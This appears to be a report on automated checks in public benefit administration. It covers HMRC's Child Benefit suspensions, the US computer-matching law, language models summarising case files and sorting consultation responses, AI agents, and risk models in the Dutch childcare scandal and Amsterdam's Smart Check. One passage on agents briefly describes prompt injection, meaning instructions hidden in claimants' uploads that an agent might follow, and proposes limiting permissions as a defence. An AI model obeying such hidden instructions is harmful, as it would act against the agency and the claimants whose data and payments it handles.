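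The Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, called HMRC's approach cavalier in November 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026). The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, opened its own inquiry in April 2026 and invited evidence until 3 July. At the end of October it still listed no report from the inquiry, so it has made no findings on the case yet. In a broader report in March, it had expressed concern that the government was doing too little to assure the public that its use of data analytics against fraud was appropriate.

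### How many families lost payments wrongly

The published figures range from under 4,000 to over 17,000. They differ mainly because HMRC was still working through the cases, but also because it made counting errors. Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive to the Treasury Committee, includes corrected monthly totals.

| Published figure | Date of the data | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
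| 3,673 | 31 October 2025 | Claimants confirmed eligible so far; corrected figure 2,500 |
| 14,994 | 30 November 2025 | The same, after most of the payroll checks; corrected figure 10,800 |
| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | Claimants with payments restored, 71% of the total; corrected figure 12,800 |
| 14,156 | April 2026 | 8,829 confirmed eligible plus 5,327 cleared by the payroll check |
| "Over 8000" | June 2026 | Apparently the 8,829 alone |
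| 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | All claimants confirmed eligible, about 60% of the total |

The National Audit Office's press release says that over 8,000 genuine claimants lost payments without warning. That total is too low, because the 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared had also lost their payments without warning. A note to the same press release puts the share of eligible claimants at 59%, or about 14,000 people.

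The January figure of 17,048 was too high. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises an earlier letter from Marks, HMRC had included cases it had assessed but never opened. The best current figure is 14,400.

HMRC's counts of eligible and ineligible claimants are both somewhat uncertain. It accepted some people's word over the phone, and its simplified payroll check gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, so a few of the 14,400 it found eligible may really have left the country. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply. Its count of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, after it had told MPs that the people in its 5,600 open cases had not answered and that it deemed them to have emigrated. Families that had emigrated would be expected not to reply, but Pearson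 also ignored HMRC's letter, because she thought it was a scam, and got in touch only when her money stopped. By July, successful challenges had helped to reduce the ineligible total to 9,300.

This also makes the rollout hard to compare with the pilot. The share of investigated matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Moving the payroll check cannot have caused the fall by itself, because the auditors counted the people the check cleared in both periods. HMRC thinks the phone confirmations explain the difference, and they probably did make eligibility easier to establish. The five-year search may also have contributed by picking up old trips. Because the check was moved, more than 5,000 families lost money even though their jobs were already in HMRC's own records.

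### The 2026 redesign

HMRC started opening enquiries again in March 2026, at first only 50 a week, with a separate team checking how staff handled each one. HMRC now checks payroll records before contacting a claimant. The Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its data, and HMRC excludes claimants who travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. The first form has 15 questions, but each claimant can skip most of them.

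The most important change is that HMRC no longer suspends payments before claimants have had a month to reply. They then have a further month before it makes a final decision.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, according to Marks. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the 2025 rollout. This figure may well change, because in 2025 eligible claimants tended to answer first and ineligible cases took months to close. So far, even with the better checks, a letter has a roughly even chance of going to a family that is entitled to the money.

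The savings have been smaller than planned. HMRC estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million before costs, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had projected £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects less than the roughly £350 million in the 2024 budget. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to return to searching a longer period of travel, this time with a safeguard for absences that predate the claim.

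### The American rule: verify, notify and wait

The United States has had a law on this problem since 1988, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act. Congress passed it out of concern that people could lose benefits because of inaccurate data. Federal agencies had been matching records since at least 1977, when "Project Match" compared the federal payroll with lists of welfare recipients. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, describes the law for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

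The Act applies when agencies compare computerised records to check eligibility for federal benefit programmes or to recover money paid under them. It also applies to comparisons that use federal personnel records. The agencies need a written agreement and a cost-benefit analysis. Each federal agency involved must have a Data Integrity Board of its own senior officials to approve the agreement and oversee the matching.

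An agency may not suspend, reduce, end or refuse a benefit because of a match until it has done three things:

1. It has independently verified the information. If a match shows a bank account, for example, the agency has to confirm how much is in it, whether the claimant can actually use the money, and when. The account might hold a disabled relative's savings.
2. It has sent the person its findings and explained how to contest them.
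3. It has waited for the programme's normal response period to end, or for 30 days if there is none.

A Data Integrity Board can waive verification if the information is limited to a person's identity and the amount of federal benefit the source agency pays them, and if the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. The exception makes sense because the source agency knows what it pays, so the receiving agency doesn't need to infer anything. A record of an outward flight would not qualify. The person still gets notice and time to respond. An agency may act during the notice period only if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

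The Act does not cover comparisons that officials make by hand, or the records of foreigners without permanent residence, such as the students who lost visas after a search of the FBI's crime database. It also exempts statistical research, many law-enforcement and security matches, tax administration, and some checks of benefit payments to prisoners. Matches by inspectors general, who investigate fraud and waste inside federal agencies, are also exempt. The Act could therefore cover a comparison of travel and benefit records if a benefits agency ran it, but not if an inspector general ran it during an investigation.

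Agencies have also disagreed about which matches the Act covers. Ortiz reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, attributed this partly to unclear guidance. The disagreement makes it hard to tell how reliably claimants get the Act's protection.

Many checks now take place before the government makes a payment. The Treasury's Do Not Pay system lets agencies compare the people and companies they are about to pay with several databases, including records of deaths, debts to the government and contractors barred from federal work. A match is a reason for the paying agency to look more closely, and that agency remains responsible for the decision. Congress has allowed the system's matching agreements to run longer than usual, but it still requires agencies to verify the information before stopping a benefit. Checking before the first payment avoids having to recover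 money later. But for someone who depends on a monthly benefit, a payment withheld because of a false death record has much the same effect as a suspension.

### The British and American designs compared

HMRC's 2025 process would have broken the American rule at the point where it did the most harm.

| | US Act | HMRC, 2025 | HMRC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board in each federal agency approves and oversees the matching | A cross-government board approved the data sharing; nobody at HMRC owned the whole process | A group led by directors oversees Child Benefit checks |
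| Costs and benefits | Analysis required | Estimate from the pilot, not revised when the process changed | New estimate due with the autumn budget |
| Checking the match | Before the adverse action | Payroll check after suspension | Payroll check before any contact |
| Notice | Before the adverse action | In the same letter as the suspension | A month before suspension |
| If the person does not reply | The agency must still have verified the information | Payment ends | Suspension, then payment ends after another month |

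The last row contains the main remaining difference. A payroll record can show that a claimant is still in the UK, but the lack of one does not show that they have left, because they may be self-employed or caring for children full time. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, most cases involve people who are self-employed or on benefits. HMRC's check removes some of the wrong matches but does not verify the remaining matches, which the American Act would require.

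### Before the payment stops

By a rough estimate from the 2025 figures, an upfront payroll check would have spared about 5,300 families a suspension but still left some 8,800 eligible families without payments. That is almost as many as the 9,000 claimants whom HMRC had by then found ineligible. Asking families before suspending payments could have protected both groups of families, except those who did not answer in time.

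Waiting costs money, because people who have left the UK receive the benefit for longer and HMRC may find it hard to recover the payments from abroad. But the amounts are modest. At 2026 rates, Child Benefit is about £117 a month for one child and £195 for two. One more month of payments to 9,300 ineligible claimants would come to between £1 million and £2 million, even if HMRC recovered none of it. HMRC estimates that the same exercise saved £60 million.

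Notice before suspension therefore matters most, and the people it does not reach have the greatest need for an independent check. Pearson might still have lost her payments under the 2026 process, a month later than she did. HMRC is looking at border entry records, other benefit data and credit reference data, but has not yet found another source that reliably shows where someone lives. Until it does, officials are needed most in cases where there is no payroll record and the person has not replied. The official has to get new information, for example by phoning the family or asking the child's school, while the payments continue.

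## AI that summarises files, gathers facts and drafts reports

Phoning families and reading their files takes time, and agencies increasingly use language models to help with both and to write up the results. These tasks come before a decision and do not themselves grant or refuse anything, so the law often treats them more lightly. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some of them from its rules for high-risk systems. But an official who decides from a summary may know little about the case beyond what the summary contains.

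| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Typical error | What the official has to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a case file | Notes, forms, medical reports | A page or two for whoever decides | Omission, or an old fact presented as current | The summary with the documents, especially recent ones and those that help the claimant |
| Drafting questions to a claimant | The claim and any reply to it, such as an employer's | A list of questions | A missing question | The questions with the points in dispute and the legal test |
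| Drafting letters and decisions | The facts, the outcome, a template | A letter with reasons | Standard wording, or reasons the official never had | Facts with the file, rules with the law, reasons with the official's own |
| Sorting consultation responses | Thousands of written answers | Themes, with a count for each | A missing theme | The themes with a random sample of answers |
| Writing reports for ministers or parliament | Studies, statistics, earlier summaries | Findings with sources | Invented sources, or findings stronger than the evidence | Each source with the original, each finding with its source |

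### Why an omission is harder to catch than an invention

Suppose a disability benefit claim has an 80-page file. On page 12 a doctor writes that the claimant can walk 200 metres. On page 61 a physiotherapist adds that she can manage this about two days a week. A language model reduces the file to 15 statements, including that she can walk 200 metres.

If the model had invented that statement, an official could find out by looking for it in the file. Checking all 15 statements takes 15 searches, and page references make them quick. But here the official finds the statement on page 12, sees that it is accurate and has no reason to turn to page 61. The only sure way to find the omission is to read all 80 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Page references do not reveal omissions, because they only support the statements that the summary includes.

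Wrong emphasis is also hard to catch. A summary might mention the physiotherapist's note in its last line, after a long paragraph about a missed appointment. Checking each statement against the file would find no errors, but a hurried reader would still misunderstand the case.

Suppose the official refuses the claim because the claimant can walk far enough. The official had full power to award the benefit, but the model's selection of what to include in the summary largely determined the decision. The claimant may not know there was a summary. A human colleague could have left out the same page, but the official could have asked that colleague about the claimant. A model that tends to leave out such qualifications may also do so in thousands of files.

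### Summaries of case files

There is little evidence about summaries in live casework. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work with or on AI in the British public sector. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment of someone's care needs. The summary "called out something completely different", and if the social worker had not read it, the person might not have got the right care plan. The account is second-hand and leaves out what the error was. An official in another office who receives only the summary is less likely to notice such a mistake than a social worker who has met the person.

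Interviewees also described council staff secretly pasting case notes into ChatGPT, and one mentioned more than a thousand users a month. This puts privacy at risk, and an agency may not know which of its summaries need checking.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study, shows in more detail how a model misreads case notes. A child welfare agency in a large city wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision for so long. The researchers analysed 6,031 notes from 100 of its cases with a small version of Llama 3.1, which could run without sending the notes to an outside company. The model summarised each note, then labelled whether the summary showed work towards a goal in the family's service plan. One of the researchers labelled the same notes by hand and consulted agency staff about unclear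 ones.

| Length of case | Agreement beyond chance (1 = perfect) | Relevant notes the model missed | Irrelevant notes it labelled relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 14% | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 14% | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 15% | 47% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 13% | 38% |

The model was less reliable in the longer cases, which were the ones the agency most wanted to understand. It mostly erred by reporting work on the plan where there was none. But it also missed a note that a woman was in hospital on a "Form 1". The note gave the hospital's name only as an acronym. A local caseworker would have recognised both the acronym and "Form 1" as signs of mental health treatment, but the model identified neither.

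Better models would probably recognise a Form 1. The researchers had also removed names from the notes, which made it harder for the model to tell which parent a note was about. Other difficulties would remain, because new problems often made the plan out of date in long cases. If a parent was under house arrest, for example, a goal about visits to the child no longer described what the family needed, and even a perfectly accurate comparison with the plan would have directed attention to the wrong matter. Agency staff also saw some notes differently, such as one about a caseworker who had reluctantly mediated between separated parents when the plan called for a professional mediator.

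The study tested labels, and no caseworker used the model's summaries. It therefore cannot show how often such errors would have changed a decision.

### Questions to a claimant

The best experiment on any of these tasks took place in Colorado, where people who claim unemployment insurance after leaving a job must show that they left for an acceptable reason. The adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, often has to send questions to the claimant or the employer. If the adjudicator forgets a question, another round of letters may add weeks to the wait.

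Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for this step with the federal and state labour departments. One model read the claim and the employer's reply and suggested topics to ask about. The adjudicator chose among these topics or added others. A second model then drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

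Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 old claims, using it in alternate weeks. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without, and they produced 788 drafts in all. Six quality reviewers from the agency then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing where the drafts came from. The comparisons also included drafts by the model alone and the questions the agency had originally sent.

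| Comparison | What reviewers preferred | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone or original questions | Model 54%, original 31% (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Unaided adjudicators in the trial or original questions | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) | 105 |
| Adjudicators with the tool or without it | No clear difference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Adjudicators with the tool or model alone | Adjudicators with the tool (p < 0.001) | 202 |

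The first row suggests that AI helped, though with only 90 comparisons the result could be chance. The second row shows that people without AI beat the original questions by at least as much. They had no backlog, could see the documents on one screen and knew that someone would assess their work. They may also have been better than average, since managers helped to choose them. Comparing the tool only with past cases would have made the gains from these advantages look like an effect of AI.

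The tool didn't make the adjudicators noticeably faster either. They saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance, because on complicated claims editing took up any time the tool saved. They asked slightly more questions with the tool, 4.3 instead of 3.8. Only half thought it saved time, but all eight called it useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a tool works.

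Two adjudicators said that the tool often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. When they worked without it, their drafts were worse than their colleagues', but with it they were about as good. If this held for more people, the tool could reduce differences between officials and make up for what less experienced officials leave out. But this result comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by how the two answered a survey.

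Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias. The adjudicators used 22% of the model's drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one completely. However, the drafts in the trial contained no planted errors, and people with a backlog might edit less.

Because claimants' data had to stay on the state's own system, the researchers used a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The best models of 2026 are far more capable and might have helped more. No claimant received the new questions, so the trial did not test whether better questions would have led to more accurate decisions.

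### Letters and decisions

A draft letter can be correct in every sentence and still fit the case badly. In Lyu and colleagues' study, a consultant who had designed a drafting tool for special educational needs said parents feared that "all the plans will start looking the same", although the law requires these plans to reflect the individual child. But interviewees thought AI could guarantee a basic level of quality even when staff were tired.

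Decisions raise a further difficulty because they must give reasons. A language model can write a convincing refusal or award from the same file, depending on which an official requests, so well-written reasons are no evidence that the outcome is right. An official can guard against this by deciding the outcome and noting the main reasons before asking for a draft. If the software proposes the outcome and the letter together, the official can agree with one click but has to start again to disagree.

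### Consultation responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government software team, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult proposes themes based on all the responses, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

Consult was first tested live on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers accepted the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. The tool's F1 score was 0.76, where 1 would mean that it found every theme the reviewers found and added none that they rejected.

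Most of the corrections were for omissions. Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. They used the label "Other", meant for points that no theme covered, 793 times, while the tool used it 47 times. The tool sorted answers into the existing themes fairly well, but it rarely identified points that those themes didn't cover.

The reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake, or to mark answers that were simply negative. They later realised that Consult's original, longer list contained most of the missing themes, which were lost when the tool and the officials shortened it. People can therefore cause omissions too, even in a step meant to give them control.

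A later evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covered a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits. In it, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses and left 73% of the tool's results unchanged, with an F1 score of 0.816. When two reviewers checked the same response, their results were identical only 65% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.710. The Incubator concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process.

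Every reviewer started with the tool's answer on the screen, so that conclusion does not follow. If two people separately edit the same draft, their versions will often differ more from each other than from the draft. Officials had also revised the themes between the two measurements. Consult may well be as good as a person, but a fair test needs reviewers who have not seen its answers.

The Department for Transport tested its own tool this way. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool found about 75% of the themes that people had identified independently, and scored 0.75 for sorting. When officials started from the tool's output, the figures were 90% and 0.93. The two tests used different consultations, which may explain part of the gap, but the lower figures are the better guide to what a tool can do without help.

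Checking how the tool sorted each answer is quick. Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per answer in the Scottish test and 19 in the DWP one. That may be enough, because most answers were short and the full text was next to the tool's result. Finding a missing theme is harder, since the official has to know what thousands of other answers contain. The Department for Transport therefore has officials read a random sample of answers. It calculates the sample size needed for about 95% confidence that no main theme is missing.

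A simplified calculation shows how this works. If a share *q* of all answers mention a theme, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of *n* answers is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A sample of 59 answers has a 95% chance of including a theme that 5% of people raised. To have the same chance of finding a theme that 1% raised, the official would have to read 299. A point made by one person will almost certainly be missing, even if that person is a lawyer who has found a serious flaw in the proposal. The department's tool is meant to list rare points separately, which is useful because the importance of a point in a consultation doesn't depend only on how many people raise it.

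DSIT, the UK's technology department, has promised that officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts the responses. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every answer but did not yet trust the tool enough to do so. The Department for Transport makes checking the sorting optional and concentrates on checking the themes. This is probably the better use of officials' time, because a missing theme affects the results for everyone who raised it.

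### Reports for ministers and parliament

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report examined the partly automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book by one of his colleagues. He also found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

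The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance and recommendations had not changed.

These errors were comparatively easy to find. Rudge only had to recognise one improbable title, and anyone with a library catalogue could have checked the rest. If the report had instead left out an important study, its list of references would have looked normal. The unchanged recommendations are only partly reassuring, because when a source turns out not to exist, readers need to know what else supports the finding.

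Ministers and members of parliament are badly placed to make such checks because they rarely have the original documents, and a briefing may summarise other summaries. If a theme was lost from a consultation analysis, it will also be missing from a briefing based on that analysis. The officials who still have the originals therefore need to check a report before passing it on.

### When an agent carries out several steps

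The tools described so far stop after each output and wait for someone to use it, but an agent can continue. It might summarise the disability file, decide that more evidence is needed, write to the claimant, record her answer and change the payment. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of government officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains that a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries but no longer directs each step. The group's members, who do not speak for the OECD, share the view that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to govern them.

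An early error can now affect every later step. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and nobody catches errors along the way, only about 90% of cases will be right at every step. An official who approves only the last step may see a payment that was calculated correctly but based on a misleading summary.

Governments have begun to use agents for simpler services. Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out government services through a chat window, according to *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026). Its first service was a certificate of income, which is fairly safe because the person who asks for the certificate also receives it and can check the figure. An agent that handles claims for an agency is riskier, since the people affected may not know what it has done.

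Agencies can limit that risk by treating the permissions to read, write, contact and pay separately. One reasonable division would be:

| Permission | What can run without approval | What an official should approve first |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Records on a fixed list for this type of case | Any other record |
| Write | Notes and drafts, marked as machine-written | Changes to facts that others rely on, such as income or address |
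| Contact | Confirmations and reminders in fixed wording | Messages that start a deadline, make an accusation or demand new evidence |
| Pay | Amounts that fixed rules produce from verified data | Amounts the agent has worked out itself, new bank details, and any cut or stop |

An AI agent that reads files can expose private information. Someone can also hide instructions in a document in the hope that the agent will follow them, which is called prompt injection. An agent that reads claimants' uploads should therefore not also be able to change bank details on its own.

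An error in something an AI writes is easy to undo only while it stays in one place. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that Australian agencies should be able to roll systems back when necessary. But an agency cannot roll back a wrong income figure that other agencies have already copied. It also cannot take back a letter it has sent, and a claimant who ignores the letter may lose a benefit.

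Payments do not always need an official's approval. The Dutch child benefit system makes millions of payments without it, because fixed rules determine the amounts. That reason does not apply to an agent that interprets documents to arrive at an amount.

The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with companies and public bodies. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of the 25 organisations reported giving agents unlimited autonomy, and they commonly required human approval for irreversible actions such as payments or deleting data. Only these 25 of the 74 organisations contacted agreed to take part, so more careless ones may be missing.

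In government, an official should approve in advance any step that could harm someone while they wait for a correction, even if the step can be reversed. HMRC reversed thousands of its Child Benefit suspensions, but only after families had gone without the money. The official also needs to see the file itself before approving, because the agent's explanation of why a payment should stop is only another summary.

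## How machines choose which cases an official sees

Few agencies have the staff to check every claim, so software often chooses which cases officials review. It uses risk scores, flags or both.

A risk score is the estimated likelihood that a case contains error or fraud. A model calculates it from features such as household size and income, after learning from past cases which features tend to go with errors. The score ranks cases but doesn't show the official what is wrong, and the highest-ranked case may be entirely correct.

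A flag is a notice that a case may contain a specific error. For example, the claim form might give monthly wages of $1,800 while the payslip in the file shows $2,100. An official can check this in minutes, and the claimant can respond to it. But a flag requires some trace of the error in the file. If a claimant never mentioned a second job, the documents may all agree. The risk score could still be high, because similar households have often left out income.

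### Thresholds and staff

An agency can set a threshold and check every case that scores above it, so the workload depends on the scores. Or it can set the number of cases to check by what its staff can manage, and start with the highest scores. The threshold is then the score at which staff run out of time, so an application that they would check in a quiet month may go through unchecked in a busy one.

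Suppose that 100,000 applications contain 5,000 errors and staff can check 2,000 applications. If 40% of the 2,000 highest-scoring applications contain an error and staff find them all, they correct 800 errors and investigate 1,200 people whose applications contain no error. The other 4,200 errors go through. Doubling the staff would not double the number of errors corrected, because the next 2,000 applications have lower scores. If 25% of those contain an error, the extra staff correct only 500 more.

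The same limit applies to flags. Software that reports smaller discrepancies produces more flags, and staff then need a way to decide which to read first.

### A simulation of food assistance reviews

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Under a 2025 law, states whose overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of benefits are due to start paying part of the cost of benefits in October 2027. Many states therefore want a second official to check some cases before the first payment.

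Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated choosing cases for an official to review by risk score, by AI flag, and by both. The data came from federal quality control, for which state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases every month and interview the households again. The risk model was trained on the 2022 and 2023 records and used to score the 2024 cases.

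For the simulation, Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded and sorted them by cause. A wrongly typed wage counted as detectable because the payslip would contradict it, but unreported income did not. The simulation then generated flags at random, with an assumed accuracy, instead of using a real AI system.

| Assumption | Checking a flag | Checking one category of a case, such as earned income |
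|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance that the official corrects a real error | 80% | 50% |
| Errors within reach | 80% of detectable errors | Any error in the category |
| Wasted checks | 20% of flags are false | Every category without an error |

These figures imply how much an hour of work achieves. If *s* is the share of checked categories that contain an error, then:

errors corrected per hour with flags = 12 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 7.7

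categories corrected per hour without flags = 6 × 0.5 × *s* = 3*s*

If one category in five contains an error, an official without flags corrects 0.6 errors an hour. Even if every category contained one, the official would correct only 3 an hour. A category can contain several errors, which reduces the advantage of flags a little, but the simulation's assumptions still make that advantage large from the start.

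In the combined approach, officials check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags. Of the 49 jurisdictions in the study, 27 began at or above the 6% limit. The combination brought 26 of them below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

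Checking only flags worked well in California, but Massachusetts ran out of flags while still above the limit. Officials who check every flag correct at most 64% of the errors that flags can detect (80% of 80%) and none of the others. Officials who check every category correct about half of all errors. By this arithmetic, checking every category corrects more errors if flags miss more than about 22% of them entirely because they are undetectable, although it takes far longer.

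The direction of the result is more certain than the factor of seven. A state case study that Chohlas-Wood cites found that experienced staff needed under five minutes to check both earned and unearned income, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for those two categories. With five minutes per category, the factor falls to 3.5. It falls to 2.8 if ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time. Even in a test where the risk score identified exactly which cases contained errors, using it alone cost three times as much as the combination, because officials still had to find the errors within each case.

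The simulation fixed the share of correct flags at 80%. This share is hard to predict because it depends on how common the errors are, as it did with HMRC's travel matches. If only 20% of flags were correct, an hour spent on them would correct 1.9 errors instead of 7.7. The costs leave out building the software, and the simulation did not measure how long families would wait or how many extra documents they would have to send. The result justifies a trial on real case files to test whether a language model can come close to the assumed accuracy.

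### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for childcare. The Benefits Agency, then part of the tax authority, used a risk model for this benefit and for housing benefit every month from April 2013 to November 2019. The junior finance minister explained the model in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

The model gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. For childcare benefit, the model used features such as income, debts to the agency, whether the parent was single, and the distance between home and childcare. Each month the agency sent officials as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

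One feature recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and "no" raised the score. The agency had included it partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more mistakes in foreigners' applications. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations. The agency had already dropped the feature for childcare benefit in October 2018 because by then it predicted little. The model also used the age of a person's citizen number, which indicated how long they had lived in the country. In a second letter, the state secretary for finance acknowledged that the number's age was also linked to nationality (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022).

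Officials who received a case knew neither its score nor why the model had selected it. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Until the end of 2019, the agency applied the law so strictly that an official could stop and reclaim a parent's benefit because a document was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own share. The agency sometimes lost documents parents had sent. New applicants could wait months for their first payment. Existing recipients kept receiving their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

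Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. An official who didn't know why a parent had been selected could hardly have explained it.

Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. Under such strict rules, a trivial omission could count as an error, so this percentage is limited evidence that the model was accurate. It is a much better measure of how often officials found grounds for a cut than of how often parents had asked for money they should not have had. The agency also used the results as new examples for the model.

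The model was also only one of several ways that people were drawn into the scandal. Others included group fraud investigations and checks on people with large benefits. The model selected more than 80,000 people, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. The comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable, so the finding rests mainly on childcare benefit cases.

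The study did find careless handling in both groups. The law required a reminder before the agency stopped a benefit, but among parents in the childcare sample who had not fully answered a first letter, officials reminded only 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other. Officials also put a "treat differently" mark on 39% of the model's childcare cases, compared with 31% of the others. Every later change that a marked person reported went to a manual check, so one selection could lead to many more. The agency also passed the scores to teams investigating suspected fraud, although the government had told parliament that its group fraud investigations did not use the model.

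Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud, according to Amnesty International. Some lost their homes, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government is still compensating parents and may miss its end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The number of victims is disputed. Seven people closely involved in assessing the claims told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). Meanwhile, the state's liability may be growing. In a ruling published in November 2026, a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een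 uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model for welfare applications. Caseworkers there send suspicious applications to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, and wanted a higher share of them to find errors.

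Smart Check calculated a score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets and number of addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the city chose a type of model whose workings people can read. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city also gave journalists the code and ran tests for them on data that it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

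| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of those selected | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that city staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. When these rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't give both groups equal figures in all four rows. The rates may themselves reflect prejudice, since the city admitted that its staff's judgements were partly subjective.

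The city decided to equalise the second row, so that each group would face the same share of wrongful investigations. It retrained the model, giving more weight to Western nationals whose applications had problems and to non-Western nationals whose applications did not. In tests, most of the gap disappeared, though the model became less fair to full-time parents.

Then the city used the model on all new applications for about three months in the summer of 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly select Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly select women than men. The number of investigations rose, and the share that found a problem was hardly higher than when caseworkers chose the cases. In November the city announced it was ending the project. The Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use since September 2023.

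Smart Check therefore failed on efficiency as well as fairness. A council that represents benefit recipients had opposed it from the start, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city returned to using caseworkers, but they were biased too. When it tested their choices, it found that they were more likely to wrongly select women and Dutch nationals. Few agencies test caseworkers' choices for comparison, and without that they cannot tell whether a model is more or less biased than the people it replaces.

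### What a model cannot learn from investigated cases

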